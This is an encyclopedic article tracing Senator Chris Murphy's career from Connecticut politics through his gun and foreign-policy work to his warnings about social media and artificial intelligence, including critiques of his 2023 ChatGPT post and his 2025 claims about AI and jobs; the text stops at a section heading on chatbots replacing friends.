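# Chris Murphy: political career and entry into debates about artificial intelligence

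## From the Connecticut legislature to the US Senate, 1996 to 2022

Chris Murphy (born 1973) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who has represented Connecticut in the US Senate since January 2013. Before that he spent eight years in the state legislature and six in the US House of Representatives. For most of his time in Washington he worked chiefly on gun policy and foreign affairs. In late 2022 he began writing about loneliness and social media, and in March 2023 he took up artificial intelligence (AI). At that point he had no seat on the two committees that handle most technology bills, and in ten years in the Senate he had repeatedly lost votes and had one large win. By October 2026 he was calling AI an "existential threat", according to a headline from his office.

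### Education and state politics

Murphy studied at Exeter College, Oxford, in 1994–95 and earned his bachelor's degree from Williams College in Massachusetts in 1996. He earned a law degree from the University of Connecticut in 2002, according to the official congressional biography reproduced in Voteview's *MURPHY, Christopher (1973-)*. By then he was in his second term as a state representative. He practiced real estate and banking law at a Hartford firm, but politics was his main job almost from the start.

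In 1996 Murphy managed the campaign of Charlotte Koskoff, a Democrat who failed to unseat the Republican congresswoman Nancy Johnson. He then worked for George Jepsen, the majority leader of the state Senate, and in 1997 won a seat on the planning and zoning commission of Southington, a town in central Connecticut. A year later, at 25, he ran for the state House against Angelo Fusco, a Republican who had held the seat for 14 years and described himself as a union member and a moderate. The state's six largest unions backed Murphy anyway, and he won.

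He moved up to the state Senate in the 2002 election, winning a district that Republicans had held for more than a decade, and chaired the Public Health Committee. His best-known state law, signed in 2005 by Governor Jodi Rell, a Republican, permitted stem-cell research and prohibited human cloning. It made Connecticut the third state to allow public money for stem-cell research. State of Connecticut's *Biographies* also credits him with the state's workplace smoking ban.

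### The US House and three Senate elections

Ten years after the Koskoff campaign, Murphy himself ran against Johnson, who had served 12 terms. He beat her by about 56% to 44%, or roughly 22,000 votes, and carried 35 of the district's 41 cities and towns, including her hometown of New Britain.

In the House, Murphy helped set up the Office of Congressional Ethics, an independent body that reviews complaints against members. He also helped draft the House's 2009 health-care reform bill and wrote the Frank Melville Supportive Housing Investment Act, which reworked federal housing grants for people with severe disabilities. Congress passed the housing act in December 2010, and President Obama signed it the next month.

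Senator Joe Lieberman's retirement opened a Senate seat in 2012. Murphy defeated Susan Bysiewicz, a former Connecticut secretary of the state, in the Democratic primary. He then defeated Linda McMahon, a former wrestling executive, in the general election, which was at the time the most expensive race in Connecticut's history. At 39, he was the youngest senator in the new Congress. His current term runs to January 2031.

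| Year | Office | Main opponent | Murphy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | State House | Angelo Fusco | 55% |
| 2000 | State House | Barbara Morelli | 68% |
| 2002 | State Senate | Ann Dandrow | 53% |
| 2004 | State Senate | Christopher O'Brien | 60% |
| 2006 | US House | Nancy Johnson | 56% |
| 2008 | US House | David Cappiello | 60% |
| 2010 | US House | Sam Caligiuri | 54% |
| 2012 | US Senate | Linda McMahon | 55% |
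| 2018 | US Senate | Matt Corey | 59.5% |
| 2024 | US Senate | Matt Corey | about 59% |

### Committees and party leadership

A Senate bill normally goes first to the committee that covers its subject. The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether it gets a hearing or a vote, and many bills get neither. The minority's senior member on a committee or subcommittee, called the ranking member, leads the party's side in negotiations and questioning but cannot set the schedule. Republicans held the majority in the Congress of 2025–26, so Murphy held his senior posts as a ranking member.

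Murphy is on three committees, according to the U.S. Senate's list for that Congress. One of them, Appropriations, writes the annual spending bills, which gives its members a direct say over what agencies may do with their money. He is the ranking member of its homeland security subcommittee and also sits on its defense subcommittee. In a statement from his office, he said his priority on the defense subcommittee would be giving Connecticut's builders of jet engines, helicopters and submarines a fair shot at contracts. Before Murphy joined, no Connecticut senator had served on Appropriations since 1987.

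The Foreign Relations Committee handles treaties, ambassadors' nominations and foreign aid, and oversees the State Department. He is the ranking member of its Europe subcommittee and sits on its Near East subcommittee. The third is the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, or HELP Committee, which covers public health, schools, working conditions and retirement. He and Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and physician, advanced their Mental Health Reform Act in HELP, which approved it unanimously in March 2016. The Senate passed it that December as part of a larger health package.

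Murphy does not sit on the Commerce Committee, which has a subcommittee on consumer protection, technology and data privacy, or the Judiciary Committee, which has one on privacy, technology and the law. He can introduce technology bills and argue for them, but he has no vote on them in those committees.

Since January 2025 he has also been Deputy Secretary of the Senate Democratic Caucus, a lower-ranking post in the leadership team under Chuck Schumer.

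### Guns: Sandy Hook and the first defeat

On December 14, 2012, less than six weeks after Murphy's election to the Senate, a gunman killed 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown. Murphy still represented Newtown in the House, and gun policy became his main cause.

The Senate voted on its main response on April 17, 2013. Federal law requires licensed gun dealers to run background checks on buyers but exempts most private sellers. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed extending the checks to sales at gun shows and online. Their amendment failed even though senators voted 54 to 46 in favor.

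The amendment failed because of the filibuster, the practice of delaying Senate business by extended debate. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes. Opponents seldom have to stand and talk, because a credible threat to block a bill is enough to make leaders treat 60 as the number needed to pass it. Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) put the amendment's real support at 55, because Majority Leader Harry Reid switched to "no" at the last minute to keep his right to call the vote again.

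Murphy accused Republicans of using the filibuster to thwart 90% of Americans. The polling figure was about right, as WHYY's *Toomey background check amendment fails in Senate* also put public support above 90%. But ProPublica's tally shows that four Republicans voted yes and five Democrats, including Reid, voted no. If all five had voted yes, the total would have been 59, still one short of the 60 needed. Public support also didn't answer the opponents' stated objection, which was constitutional. Senator Roger Wicker's office, in *Wicker Opposes Expanded Background Checks* (2013), explained the Mississippi Republican's vote as a defense of the Second Amendment right to bear arms.

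### The filibuster of 2016

By 2016 Republicans controlled the Senate, so Democrats could no longer schedule votes. In June a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. Three days later, on June 15, Murphy took the floor during debate on a spending bill and said he would stay there until he saw some sign of agreement on guns.

This was a traditional speaking filibuster, but it aimed to obtain votes rather than prevent them. Brookings' *Three lessons from Chris Murphy's gun control filibuster* explains that a senator who holds the floor may yield to a colleague for a question without giving the floor up, which made the filibuster easier to sustain. Thirty-eight of Murphy's 45 Democratic colleagues and two Republicans came to ask "questions", many of which were full speeches that ended with a request for his reaction. Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin read short biographies of all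 49 victims.

Murphy gave up the Senate floor at 2:11 a.m. on June 16, after nearly 15 hours. He said he had won commitments from Republican leaders to hold votes on background checks and on gun sales to suspected terrorists, according to MPR News' *Democrats hold Senate floor until early Thursday* (2016). CT Mirror quoted him telling the chamber there was "no guarantee" that either measure would pass.

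On June 20, 2016, Murphy's background-check measure lost 44–56, according to MPR News' *Senate rejects 4 gun proposals inspired by Orlando attack* (2016). It received ten fewer yes votes than Manchin and Toomey had won in 2013. A proposal by Dianne Feinstein of California to stop people on the terror watch list from buying guns lost 47–53, according to Fox 13's *Senate rejects four gun amendments* (2016). Two Republican alternatives also failed.

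It is unclear whether the speeches produced the votes. Brookings argued that Democrats might have won them simply by threatening to object to taking up the spending bill. It still judged the night a political success because Murphy's office reported 10,000 supportive phone calls. That assessment seems fair, since he drew a great deal of attention to the issue, although he changed no law.

### From Fix NICS to the 2022 law

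The next attempt was much narrower, and Congress passed it as part of a 2018 spending law. Licensed gun dealers check buyers through the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the FBI runs. The system can only find records that other agencies have submitted. In November 2017 a man killed worshippers at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, with guns he was able to buy because the Air Force had never reported his domestic-violence conviction. Murphy and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, responded with the Fix NICS Act, which pressed agencies to submit the records that the law already called for. The act did not extend background checks to more kinds of sales or disqualify new categories of buyers.

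Murphy kept pursuing his larger aims, though his partnership with Cornyn mattered more. He introduced bills to ban assault weapons in 2017 and 2023, and in 2020 he published *The Violence Inside Us*, a book on American gun violence.

On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after a racist attack at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Murphy was presiding over the Senate when the news arrived. Within two days he was in talks with two Republicans, Cornyn and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, and with Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, then a Democrat. On June 12 ten senators from each party endorsed an outline. Cornyn walked out of the talks on June 16 amid disputes over two provisions but later returned, and the text was ready on June 21.

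To save time, Murphy offered the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act as an amendment to a pending bill that named a courthouse in Florida, so the Congressional Record (2022) prints the final gun debate under the title *Joseph Woodrow Hatchett United States Courthouse and Federal Building*. The floor log in Senate Democrats' *Roll call vote* (2022) shows that the Senate agreed to the amended bill on June 23 by 65 votes to 33. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 242* lists all 50 members of the Democratic caucus and 15 Republicans in favor. The House approved the bill 234–193 on June 24, and President Biden signed it the next day.

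The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act (P.L. 117-159)* (2022) goes through the law section by section. Its main gun provisions do the following:

- For buyers under 21, the background-check system must now contact state juvenile-justice and mental-health record keepers and the local police. Authorities have up to ten business days to decide, where a dealer could previously go ahead after three. The duty to make these contacts expires in September 2032.
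- Anyone who repeatedly buys and resells guns "to predominantly earn a profit" needs a dealer's license, and so must run checks. The old test asked whether selling guns was a principal source of livelihood.
- Buying a gun on behalf of someone who may not legally have one, a "straw purchase", is now an explicit federal crime, as is gun trafficking.
- The bar on gun ownership after a domestic-violence misdemeanor now extends to people who abused a dating partner. Earlier law had covered mainly spouses, people who lived together and parents of a shared child. A first offender in a dating relationship can regain the right after five years.
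- States can draw on $750 million for crisis programs. These include "red flag" laws, under which a judge may order the temporary removal of guns from a dangerous person, provided that the person gets a hearing, a lawyer and other protections.

The law also put billions of dollars into mental-health care and school safety. Cornyn thought the mental-health money might be the most important part.

Murphy gave up most of what he had spent a decade asking for. The law contains no assault-weapons ban and leaves the minimum age for buying a rifle at 18. Cornyn told the Senate that the negotiators had rejected a national red flag law, and Cassidy stressed that no state would have to adopt one. The law also does not require universal background checks, and so leaves out the core of the 2013 amendment and the 2016 filibuster. Its new definition of a dealer covers some private sellers, but an occasional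 sale between two individuals in the same state still needs no federal check. About one in five gun transfers is private, according to one estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service.

"This bill is a compromise. It doesn't do everything I want," Murphy said on the floor, according to the Congressional Record. He described the method as finding "the things that could get 60 votes". Cornyn praised him for being pragmatic enough to compromise, and said that Republicans had also accepted provisions outside their comfort zone.

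Murphy also predicted that the law would save thousands of lives, but early enforcement figures are too limited to test that. In the first months, the wider background checks blocked 119 sales to buyers under 21, and prosecutors brought at least 30 cases under the new trafficking provisions. His claim that it was the most significant federal law against gun violence in three decades is easier to accept, because Congress had passed nothing comparable since the assault-weapons ban of 1994. From the start, there was doubt that the coalition could hold for further legislation. Fortune (2022) noted that fewer than a third of Republican senators had supported the bill and called the outlook for more gun legislation dim. By October 2026 Murphy was fighting over enforcement. He and two other Democratic senators accused Attorney General Todd Blanche of illegally allowing gun sales to teenagers.

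### Yemen, Russia and foreign propaganda

Murphy was just as persistent in foreign policy, but had fewer successes. He was among the first members of Congress to oppose American support for the Saudi-led military campaign in Yemen, which began in 2015. In a January 2016 speech, he called for a halt to that support. He also wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia until the kingdom cut back its funding of hard-line religious teaching abroad and gave assurances that the war would not distract it from fighting al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. By late 2017, he was accusing the United States of complicity in war crimes.

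Murphy then joined Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, in invoking the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that lets Congress demand an end to military involvement it has not authorized. Both chambers passed their Yemen measure in 2019, but President Trump vetoed it, and supporters lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Murphy invoked the law again in 2026 to oppose the war with Iran.

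He has not opposed every arms transfer. In January 2024 he voted against a Sanders resolution that would have applied human-rights conditions to military aid for Israel. By April 2025 his position had changed, and he voted to cancel $8.8 billion in sales of bombs and other munitions to Israel. Both efforts failed by wide margins.

Murphy has been one of the Senate's harshest critics of Russia. He voted for new sanctions in 2017, and at a 2019 event at the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, he argued that the country would remain a threat whoever governed it.

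That concern led to his one significant law on information. In March 2016, eight months before the presidential election made Russian influence campaigns a national subject, Murphy and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the Countering Foreign Propaganda and Disinformation Act. Congress folded it into the annual defense bill that December. The law told the State Department to coordinate the government's work against propaganda from foreign states and authorized $160 million over two years. The department's Global Engagement Center, which until then had dealt with terrorist messaging, took on the job. Congress let the center's authority lapse in December 2024, after Republican critics accused it of encouraging the suppression of Americans' speech.

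The act targeted foreign governments and placed no duties on the companies whose platforms carried their material. Murphy addressed those companies only from 2022 onward, in his essays on loneliness and his bills on social media.

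## Social media, loneliness and the first warning about AI, 2022 to 2024

Murphy's interest in AI grew out of his work on loneliness. The 2022 gun law had persuaded him that the parties could still agree on some things, while most gun bills were stuck. He told Newsweek in *Looking for Unity to Fight Loneliness* (2023) that this experience spurred him to look for a new way to talk about violence and polarization. He settled on isolation, which he blamed partly on technology companies.

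### The loneliness essays

Neoliberalism is, roughly, the belief that free trade, open markets and light regulation will make a country prosperous. Murphy attacked it in "The Wreckage of Neoliberalism", an essay for The Atlantic in late 2022. *The Senator Warning Democrats of a Crisis Unfolding Beneath Their Noses* (Pogue, 2024) recounts a December 2022 speech in which he warned Democrats that they were ignoring an obvious crisis. After the 2024 election, he wrote that the left had "never fully grappled" with the wreckage of neoliberalism, according to *Chris Murphy Wants Democrats to Break Up With Neoliberalism*, an article his office reposted.

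Murphy explained his diagnosis more fully in *The Politics of Loneliness*, which The Bulwark published on December 13, 2022. He named two main causes. The first was that digital contact was replacing time spent in person, and people who scrolled through flattering pictures of other lives came away envious. The second was the decline of churches, unions, sports teams and local shops, because globalization had drained local economies and people with two or three jobs had no time for a civic club. He argued that isolation damaged health and also fed political anger, since people with no town, church or trade to belong to were easier targets for demagogues.

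That last step is the weakest. For his claims about health, Murphy could cite Jonathan Haidt of New York University, who links Instagram to self-harm among teenage girls, and the economist Angus Deaton on the lost status of rural white men. But he also used loneliness to explain the 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, without giving evidence that the marchers were lonelier than anyone else.

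Most of his remedies were economic. He wanted to bring industry back to the United States under a policy of "economic nationalism". Weigel's *Chris Murphy vs. the cults* reports that he used the term again in his 2026 book, *Crisis of the Common Good*. He also proposed subsidies for local newspapers and civic groups, and antitrust action against the chains that had driven out small shops. He favored higher age limits and more legal liability for technology companies. Murphy did not mention AI, but he argued that the consequences of new technology are not "value-neutral" and that government should steer the companies toward products that make people happier, reasoning he soon applied to AI.

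On July 18, 2023, Murphy and Tina Smith, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *National Strategy for Social Connection Act*. It would have created a White House office to coordinate federal agencies' work on isolation. The office would also have issued national guidelines on social contact, much like those on sleep and nutrition, according to *Support Grows for Murphy Legislation to Establish National Strategy to Combat Loneliness*, a release from Murphy's office. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have received money for research. The bill went to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and did not become law. Murphy reintroduced it in 2026, as his office announced in *Murphy Introduces Bill to Tackle Loneliness and Social Disconnection*.

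### Children and recommendation algorithms

His social media bills were more coercive and drew more Republican support. In April 2023 he introduced the Protecting Kids on Social Media Act with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and the Republicans Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Katie Britt of Alabama. The bill would have barred children under 13 from holding accounts and required a parent's consent for teenagers. Platforms could not have used recommendation algorithms, which choose what a user sees next, to suggest content to them. According to Connecticut Public's *Kids under 13 would be barred from social media* (2023), a parent would have had to show a valid ID, and younger children could still have viewed anything that required no login. Murphy told Walsh (2023), a radio reporter, that he saw "real hope" of reaching 60 votes because the four sponsors came from such different political backgrounds.

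A week after introducing the bill, he spent 90 minutes with high school students in suburban Connecticut. The bill's ban on personalized feeds alarmed them most. He built a New York Times essay around their reaction, and the Salt Lake Tribune reprinted it as *Big Tech algorithms are killing kids’ sense of discovery* (2023). Much of the essay covers familiar harms. He cited the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate, which reported that TikTok could show a new user suicide-related content in under three minutes. His more original complaint was that teenagers now relied on algorithms to find things for them, so they never learned by trial and error what they liked.

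The technology blog Techdirt called this a moral panic in *Techno Moral Panics Are Making Senators Desperately Ridiculous*. It criticized Murphy's fond memory of waiting by the radio for a favorite song, arguing that a radio listener heard whatever the disc jockey chose, whereas anyone online can search, sample and compare. That criticism is fair, and one conversation with students is weak evidence for what Murphy called the "death of exploration". But Techdirt also asserted that social media has mostly helped children, a stronger claim than the American Psychological Association's 2023 finding that social media is "not inherently beneficial or harmful to young people". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, used that finding against the sponsors in *Social media’s effects on children are not yet clear*. Murphy wrote that it was no coincidence that teenage sadness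 and suicide rose as algorithmic feeds spread. The timing suggests a link but doesn't establish that the feeds caused the rise.

The first bill soon ran into trouble. The Verge relayed a Washington Post report that Republican leaders were withdrawing their support and that a new draft had dropped age verification and parental consent. The limits on algorithms stayed. In 2024 the sponsors introduced a successor, the Kids Off Social Media Act, with Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, in Cotton's place. *Schatz, Cruz, Murphy, Britt Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Keep Kids Safe*, a release from Schatz's office, sets out its main provisions:

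- Children under 13 could not create or keep social media accounts.
- Platforms could not use algorithms to push targeted content to anyone under 17.
- The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce both rules.
- Schools would have to block social media on networks that receive federal money.

Murphy wanted the law to treat such algorithms "just like nicotine or alcohol". He had no vote on the Commerce Committee, so Cruz's support was valuable, especially once Cruz became its chairman in 2025. That June the committee sent the bill to the full Senate without amendment, along with a report, *Kids Off Social Media Act* (2025). The bill's official record lists 12 cosponsors from both parties, and a House version (2026) followed in February 2026. Cruz still hoped to move the bill that May, according to The Washington Times (2026). Modern Action's bill-tracking page, *Kids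 Off Social Media Act*, shows that the bill was still waiting for a floor vote in August 2026. That month the committee approved several other children's bills, listed in *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

### The post of March 26, 2023

Murphy had entered the AI debate a month before the first of these social media bills. On the night of March 26, 2023, he wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT, OpenAI's four-month-old chatbot, had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He claimed that the skill "wasn't built into the model", that nobody had programmed the chatbot to learn it, and that it "decided to teach itself" and then shared its knowledge with anyone who asked. He ended, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Gizmodo (2023) reproduced the full text with a date of March 27, probably because of the time difference.

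In *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom*, The Daily Beast cited a source "with close knowledge of the situation" who said that Murphy had drawn this from a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit. The Daily Beast did not give the presentation's title or report when Murphy had seen it, but the description fits "The A.I. Dilemma", a talk the two men gave that month. The account is plausible, but it depends on one unnamed person.

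Harris had made the same move from social media to AI. He was well known from *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix film about the dangers of social media. On the podcast Technically Optimistic, he said that the new language models had taken him by surprise. His main worry was that competition was driving companies to deploy AI too quickly for anyone to make safe decisions, a concern that applies whether or not a chatbot can decide anything itself.

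### How ChatGPT learned chemistry

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The training software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a passage, the model calculates a probability for every token that could follow. The software compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token more likely next time.

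Suppose a textbook states that hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide react to form water and sodium chloride. Given the text up to the second "sodium", the model assigns "chloride" a probability of 0.2. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.61. If further training raises the probability to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.11. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over an enormous number of passages.

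Memorizing helps a model predict sentences that recur word for word, but chemistry texts also contain many variations. The model learns chemistry because parameters that capture a general pattern, such as which acid yields which salt, produce better predictions across these variations. OpenAI then trained it further, using sample answers and human ratings, so that it would respond to questions instead of merely continuing a text.

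Murphy's phrase "taught itself" is misleading, though it has some basis. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told The Daily Beast that humans give ChatGPT vast amounts of text and that it "is trained to predict the next token". But nobody prepared chemistry lessons for it or marked its answers during this first stage of training. Engineers call the method "self-supervised learning" because the text itself supplies the correct answers.

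Murphy was generous in calling ChatGPT's chemistry "advanced" in March 2023. Chemists who replied to him found its grasp of their subject "superficial and often wrong", according to Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can’t ‘Decide’ to Do Anything*. Their verdict applies only to the chatbot as it was that month.

His claim that chemistry "wasn't built into the model" is wrong if he meant that the knowledge came from nowhere. Mitchell pointed out in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that the training data included a great deal of writing about chemistry. His next claim, that nobody programmed it, is much more accurate. A conventional chemistry program needs someone to write out the rules for balancing an equation, but a language model does not.

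Researchers call this kind of skill an emergent capability, meaning that it appears in a trained model although the developers did not program it or specifically aim for it. Developers can predict fairly well how far a larger model's average error will fall, but they are worse at predicting which skills it will gain, and they may discover some only by testing the finished model. Researchers disagree about how suddenly such skills appear, partly because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can make steady progress look like a jump. Even so, a company can release a model without knowing everything it can do, which is a sound reason for concern and the strongest point in Murphy's post.

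Vice also accepted that developers do not train a language model for every task it can perform, but attributed this to "in-context learning", the model's use of instructions and examples in a user's prompt. That doesn't explain how knowledge of chemistry got into the model's parameters.

The word "decided" has no such defense. OpenAI chose the training text, set prediction as the goal and ran the training. The model could not choose what to study and, in Mitchell's words, "has no intentions". It did not choose to share its knowledge either. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Gizmodo that ChatGPT answers the public's questions because OpenAI gave it an interface for doing so.

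Some of the corrections overstated their case. Twitter added a readers' note calling ChatGPT "a system of averages" and denying that it did any "actual learning", although adjusting parameters to improve predictions is what the field means by learning. Bender also said that such systems mimic language without understanding it or reasoning. The objection to Murphy's word "decided" doesn't depend on that claim, which is much more disputed and which later models have made harder to defend.

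### The critics and Murphy's reply

Mitchell's reply became the best known. She called the post "dangerously misinformed" and wrote, "Every sentence is incorrect." Taken literally, that was too harsh, since the sentence about programming was roughly right and the last two were a prediction and a judgement. Mitchell later wrote that she wished she had been more polite, but she stood by the substance of her criticism. She had been alarmed to see an influential politician spread false and frightening claims to more than a million followers. She thought people already attributed too much agency to chatbots and trusted them too readily.

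Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, was more concerned about what the post left out. He had advised the Biden White House and helped write its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles published in 2022. He told VentureBeat that fear of hypothetical machines was drawing attention away from automated systems that were already hurting people. He gave the example of tax enforcement, where Black taxpayers were audited at three times the rate of white taxpayers. He also wanted strict rules for any system that operated as a suicide hotline, whether or not it was ChatGPT.

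In the same interview he spoke of "disinformation" and an "organized campaign of fear-mongering". He meant a wider effort to influence leaders, including a "show-and-tell in D.C. and San Francisco", and did not accuse Murphy, whom he considered "genuinely concerned". He admitted that he didn't know who was behind the suspected campaign.

Murphy answered within hours. He wrote that it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech", but that he was "pretty sure" he had the premise right. He restated it without mentioning chemistry, saying that handing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous and that the country was not having a serious conversation about it. In later posts, which Mitchell quotes, he said that he knew AI did not learn "like a human", that he had been "using shorthand", and that he was not talking about AI "going rogue and destroying humanity". He claimed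 that his critics wanted to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology".

The shorthand defense works for "taught itself", which is close to how engineers talk, but not for "decided", which implied that the chatbot had a will of its own and made the post frightening. The charge of bullying was weaker still, since Mitchell favored requiring transparency and accountability from technology companies, and Bender told The Daily Beast that "we desperately need smart regulation" of data collection, automated decisions and synthetic text. Meredith Broussard of New York University was kinder, describing Murphy to Gizmodo as a lawmaker "learning in public".

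His mistake still mattered for the regulation that he and his critics both wanted, because saying that a chatbot decides what to learn and whom to tell makes its maker seem less responsible. Bender asked who is accountable when ChatGPT puts out false information, and she thought OpenAI would prefer that it be someone else. A senator who wants to regulate the company therefore has good reason to describe the training as something the company did.

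None of this refutes Murphy's judgement that society was unprepared. The United States had little binding regulation of AI in March 2023, and the White House blueprint was only a statement of principles. Even The Daily Beast, in an article that mocked Murphy, conceded he was right that "we aren't ready". He and his critics disagreed about what the country was unready for. Murphy wrote that something was coming, while Venkatasubramanian told VentureBeat that "something is already here". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Gizmodo that hype was obscuring how heavily AI depended on a few firms.

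The argument grew days later, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Mitchell refused to sign because she thought the letter mixed reasonable demands with "breathless hype".

### From the post to the end of 2024

Murphy returned to AI in the New York Times essay of July 2023, where his focus shifted from what a machine might decide to what people would lose. He wrote that machines already helped people find a song they liked and would soon create the song as well. He expected a "spiritual loss" as people outsourced "exploration and trial and error", and predicted that the psychological impact would make that of social media "look like child's play".

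Murphy was arguing by analogy, but the two cases differ. Many of the harms he attributed to social media came from envy, dangerous content and feeds designed to hold attention. A company could in principle reduce those harms with a better product. His worry about AI applied even if the machine worked perfectly, because he thought effort made the result satisfying. He offered no evidence for the size of this effect, and it is hard to see what a regulator could do about it. He proposed only a "broader dialogue" about whether people would be happier once machines did the work.

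Murphy's legislation in these years dealt with AI only indirectly. The two children's bills limited recommendation algorithms, which are a form of AI in the broad sense, but the limits applied to social media feeds and not to chatbots. He told Politico, in *‘I care about it’*, that it was not too late to regulate social media properly: "We haven't tried." At a forum in March 2024, he said that unregulated social media could "drive Americans mad" and called China "much more thoughtful" about protecting its young people (Mendoza, 2024, *US lawmaker says China is ‘more thoughtful’ about protecting children*). China restricts what young people can see on the platforms and how long they can spend there.

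In *The Spiritual Unspooling of America*, an essay for The New Republic, Murphy named four sources of national unease: the pace and nature of technological change, loneliness, consumerism, and a loss of control over work and family life. In a June 2025 essay, he accused the AI companies of a "fraud" on the public, according to Perrigo (2025) in *TIME100 AI 2025*.

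## The case against unregulated AI, 2025

In March 2023, Murphy had posted a warning about a chatbot that decided things for itself. By 2025 he was criticizing AI companies. He argued that they were racing one another for profit, that the race would cause Americans to lose their jobs and friendships, and that only government could limit it.

In March 2025 Murphy traveled to Silicon Valley to meet AI companies, venture capitalists, whistleblowers and academics, an aide told the news site Axios. The companies and investors told him that beating China was worth any sacrifice. He was skeptical, partly because he had seen the industry change its position on regulation. He wrote that leaders such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had embraced regulation on visits to Capitol Hill and then backed away from it once Trump was back in office.

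Murphy made his case in four places in 2025. During a congressional trip to France and Romania, he spoke at Sciences Po, the political studies institute in Paris, in response to a speech Vice President JD Vance had given in the city on February 11. He published his Substack essay accusing the AI industry of fraud on June 16. TIME profiled him on August 28 in its list of influential people in AI. On September 29 he spoke at a Brookings event about the search for purpose in the age of AI.

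### Five claims

Murphy usually ran several claims together, but they need different evidence:

- AI companies care only about profit, and their talk of ethics is "whitewash".
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, will destroy more jobs than it creates.
- Chatbots will take the place of human friends.
- The companies have built machines that they can neither understand nor control.
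- Regulation would help the United States against China.

In 2025, Murphy put more emphasis on AI's economic and social harms than on the danger of machines that nobody understands or controls. AI could cost people jobs and friendships even if it did exactly what its makers intend. When his office announced the June essay, it warned of "existential risks", by which it meant risks to the economy and to "collective well-being", not to human survival.

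Murphy did not oppose AI itself. In Paris, he predicted that it would probably be bigger than the printing press or the internet, and that it would speed up medical advances and make production cheaper, according to his office's *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe*.

Murphy went too far in calling profit "the only value that guides the AI industry". He based the claim on his own meetings, where he could observe how executives behaved but not everything they valued. He also didn't need it to argue for regulation, because even well-meaning executives have a reason to hurry. A company that delays a product to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Regulation removes that disadvantage among the companies it covers.

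### Jobs

In the June essay, Murphy predicted "massive and devastating" job displacement, which he called "just common sense". He added that the industry would not create enough new jobs to replace those lost, and that companies would send many of the new jobs to countries with lower wages.

At Brookings, Murphy said that AI, and AGI in particular, could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Murphy Addresses AI's Potential Impact on Jobs and Social Connection* (2025), a machine-written summary of his office's release. Murphy had dismissed Anthropic's ethical talk as whitewash, but he probably took the figure from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out 50% of entry-level office jobs.

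Amodei has since become more cautious. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 he was avoiding specific predictions and writing of "unusually painful" disruption. Altman had meanwhile accused companies of "AI-washing", or using AI as a scapegoat for layoffs.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, shared Murphy's alarm. He cited experts who thought AI could drive unemployment to 10–20% within five years, according to Fortune (2025). Data from 2026 can show whether the job market is moving in that direction, though they can't refute a forecast for 2030.

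So far the clearest signs are among young workers. US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found no widespread displacement, but they did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This figure is a gap between groups, not a count of lost jobs, since some of these young people may have found work in less exposed fields. The finding supports Murphy's focus on entry-level work, though the gap is far smaller than half.

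The economist Liya Palagashvili explained in testimony to the HELP Committee, on which Murphy sits, why automation need not reduce employment. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine may take over some of them without making the worker unnecessary. Whether employment falls then depends largely on whether lower costs increase demand. Suppose 100 analysts produce 100 reports a week, and AI takes over 40% of the work on each. Sixty analysts could now produce those 100 reports, but if lower prices lead clients to order 167, the firm needs all 100 analysts.

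She concluded that the evidence so far showed no broad job losses from AI. A regional workforce official similarly told a Senate hearing, transcribed by Rev, that AI was reshaping far more jobs than it was replacing and that employers in her area were not describing mass unemployment. The official's testimony is useful but covers only one region, and employers have little reason to announce future cuts.

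Murphy's best answer is that AGI would be different. In the example, the analysts keep their jobs because they still do 60% of the work. If AI could do nearly all of that work and most of the new tasks that growing demand created, extra orders would bring back few workers. Evidence from today's tools can't show whether that will happen. His prediction is a reasonable fear about a future technology, but he was wrong to present it as common sense.

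### Chatbots in place of friends

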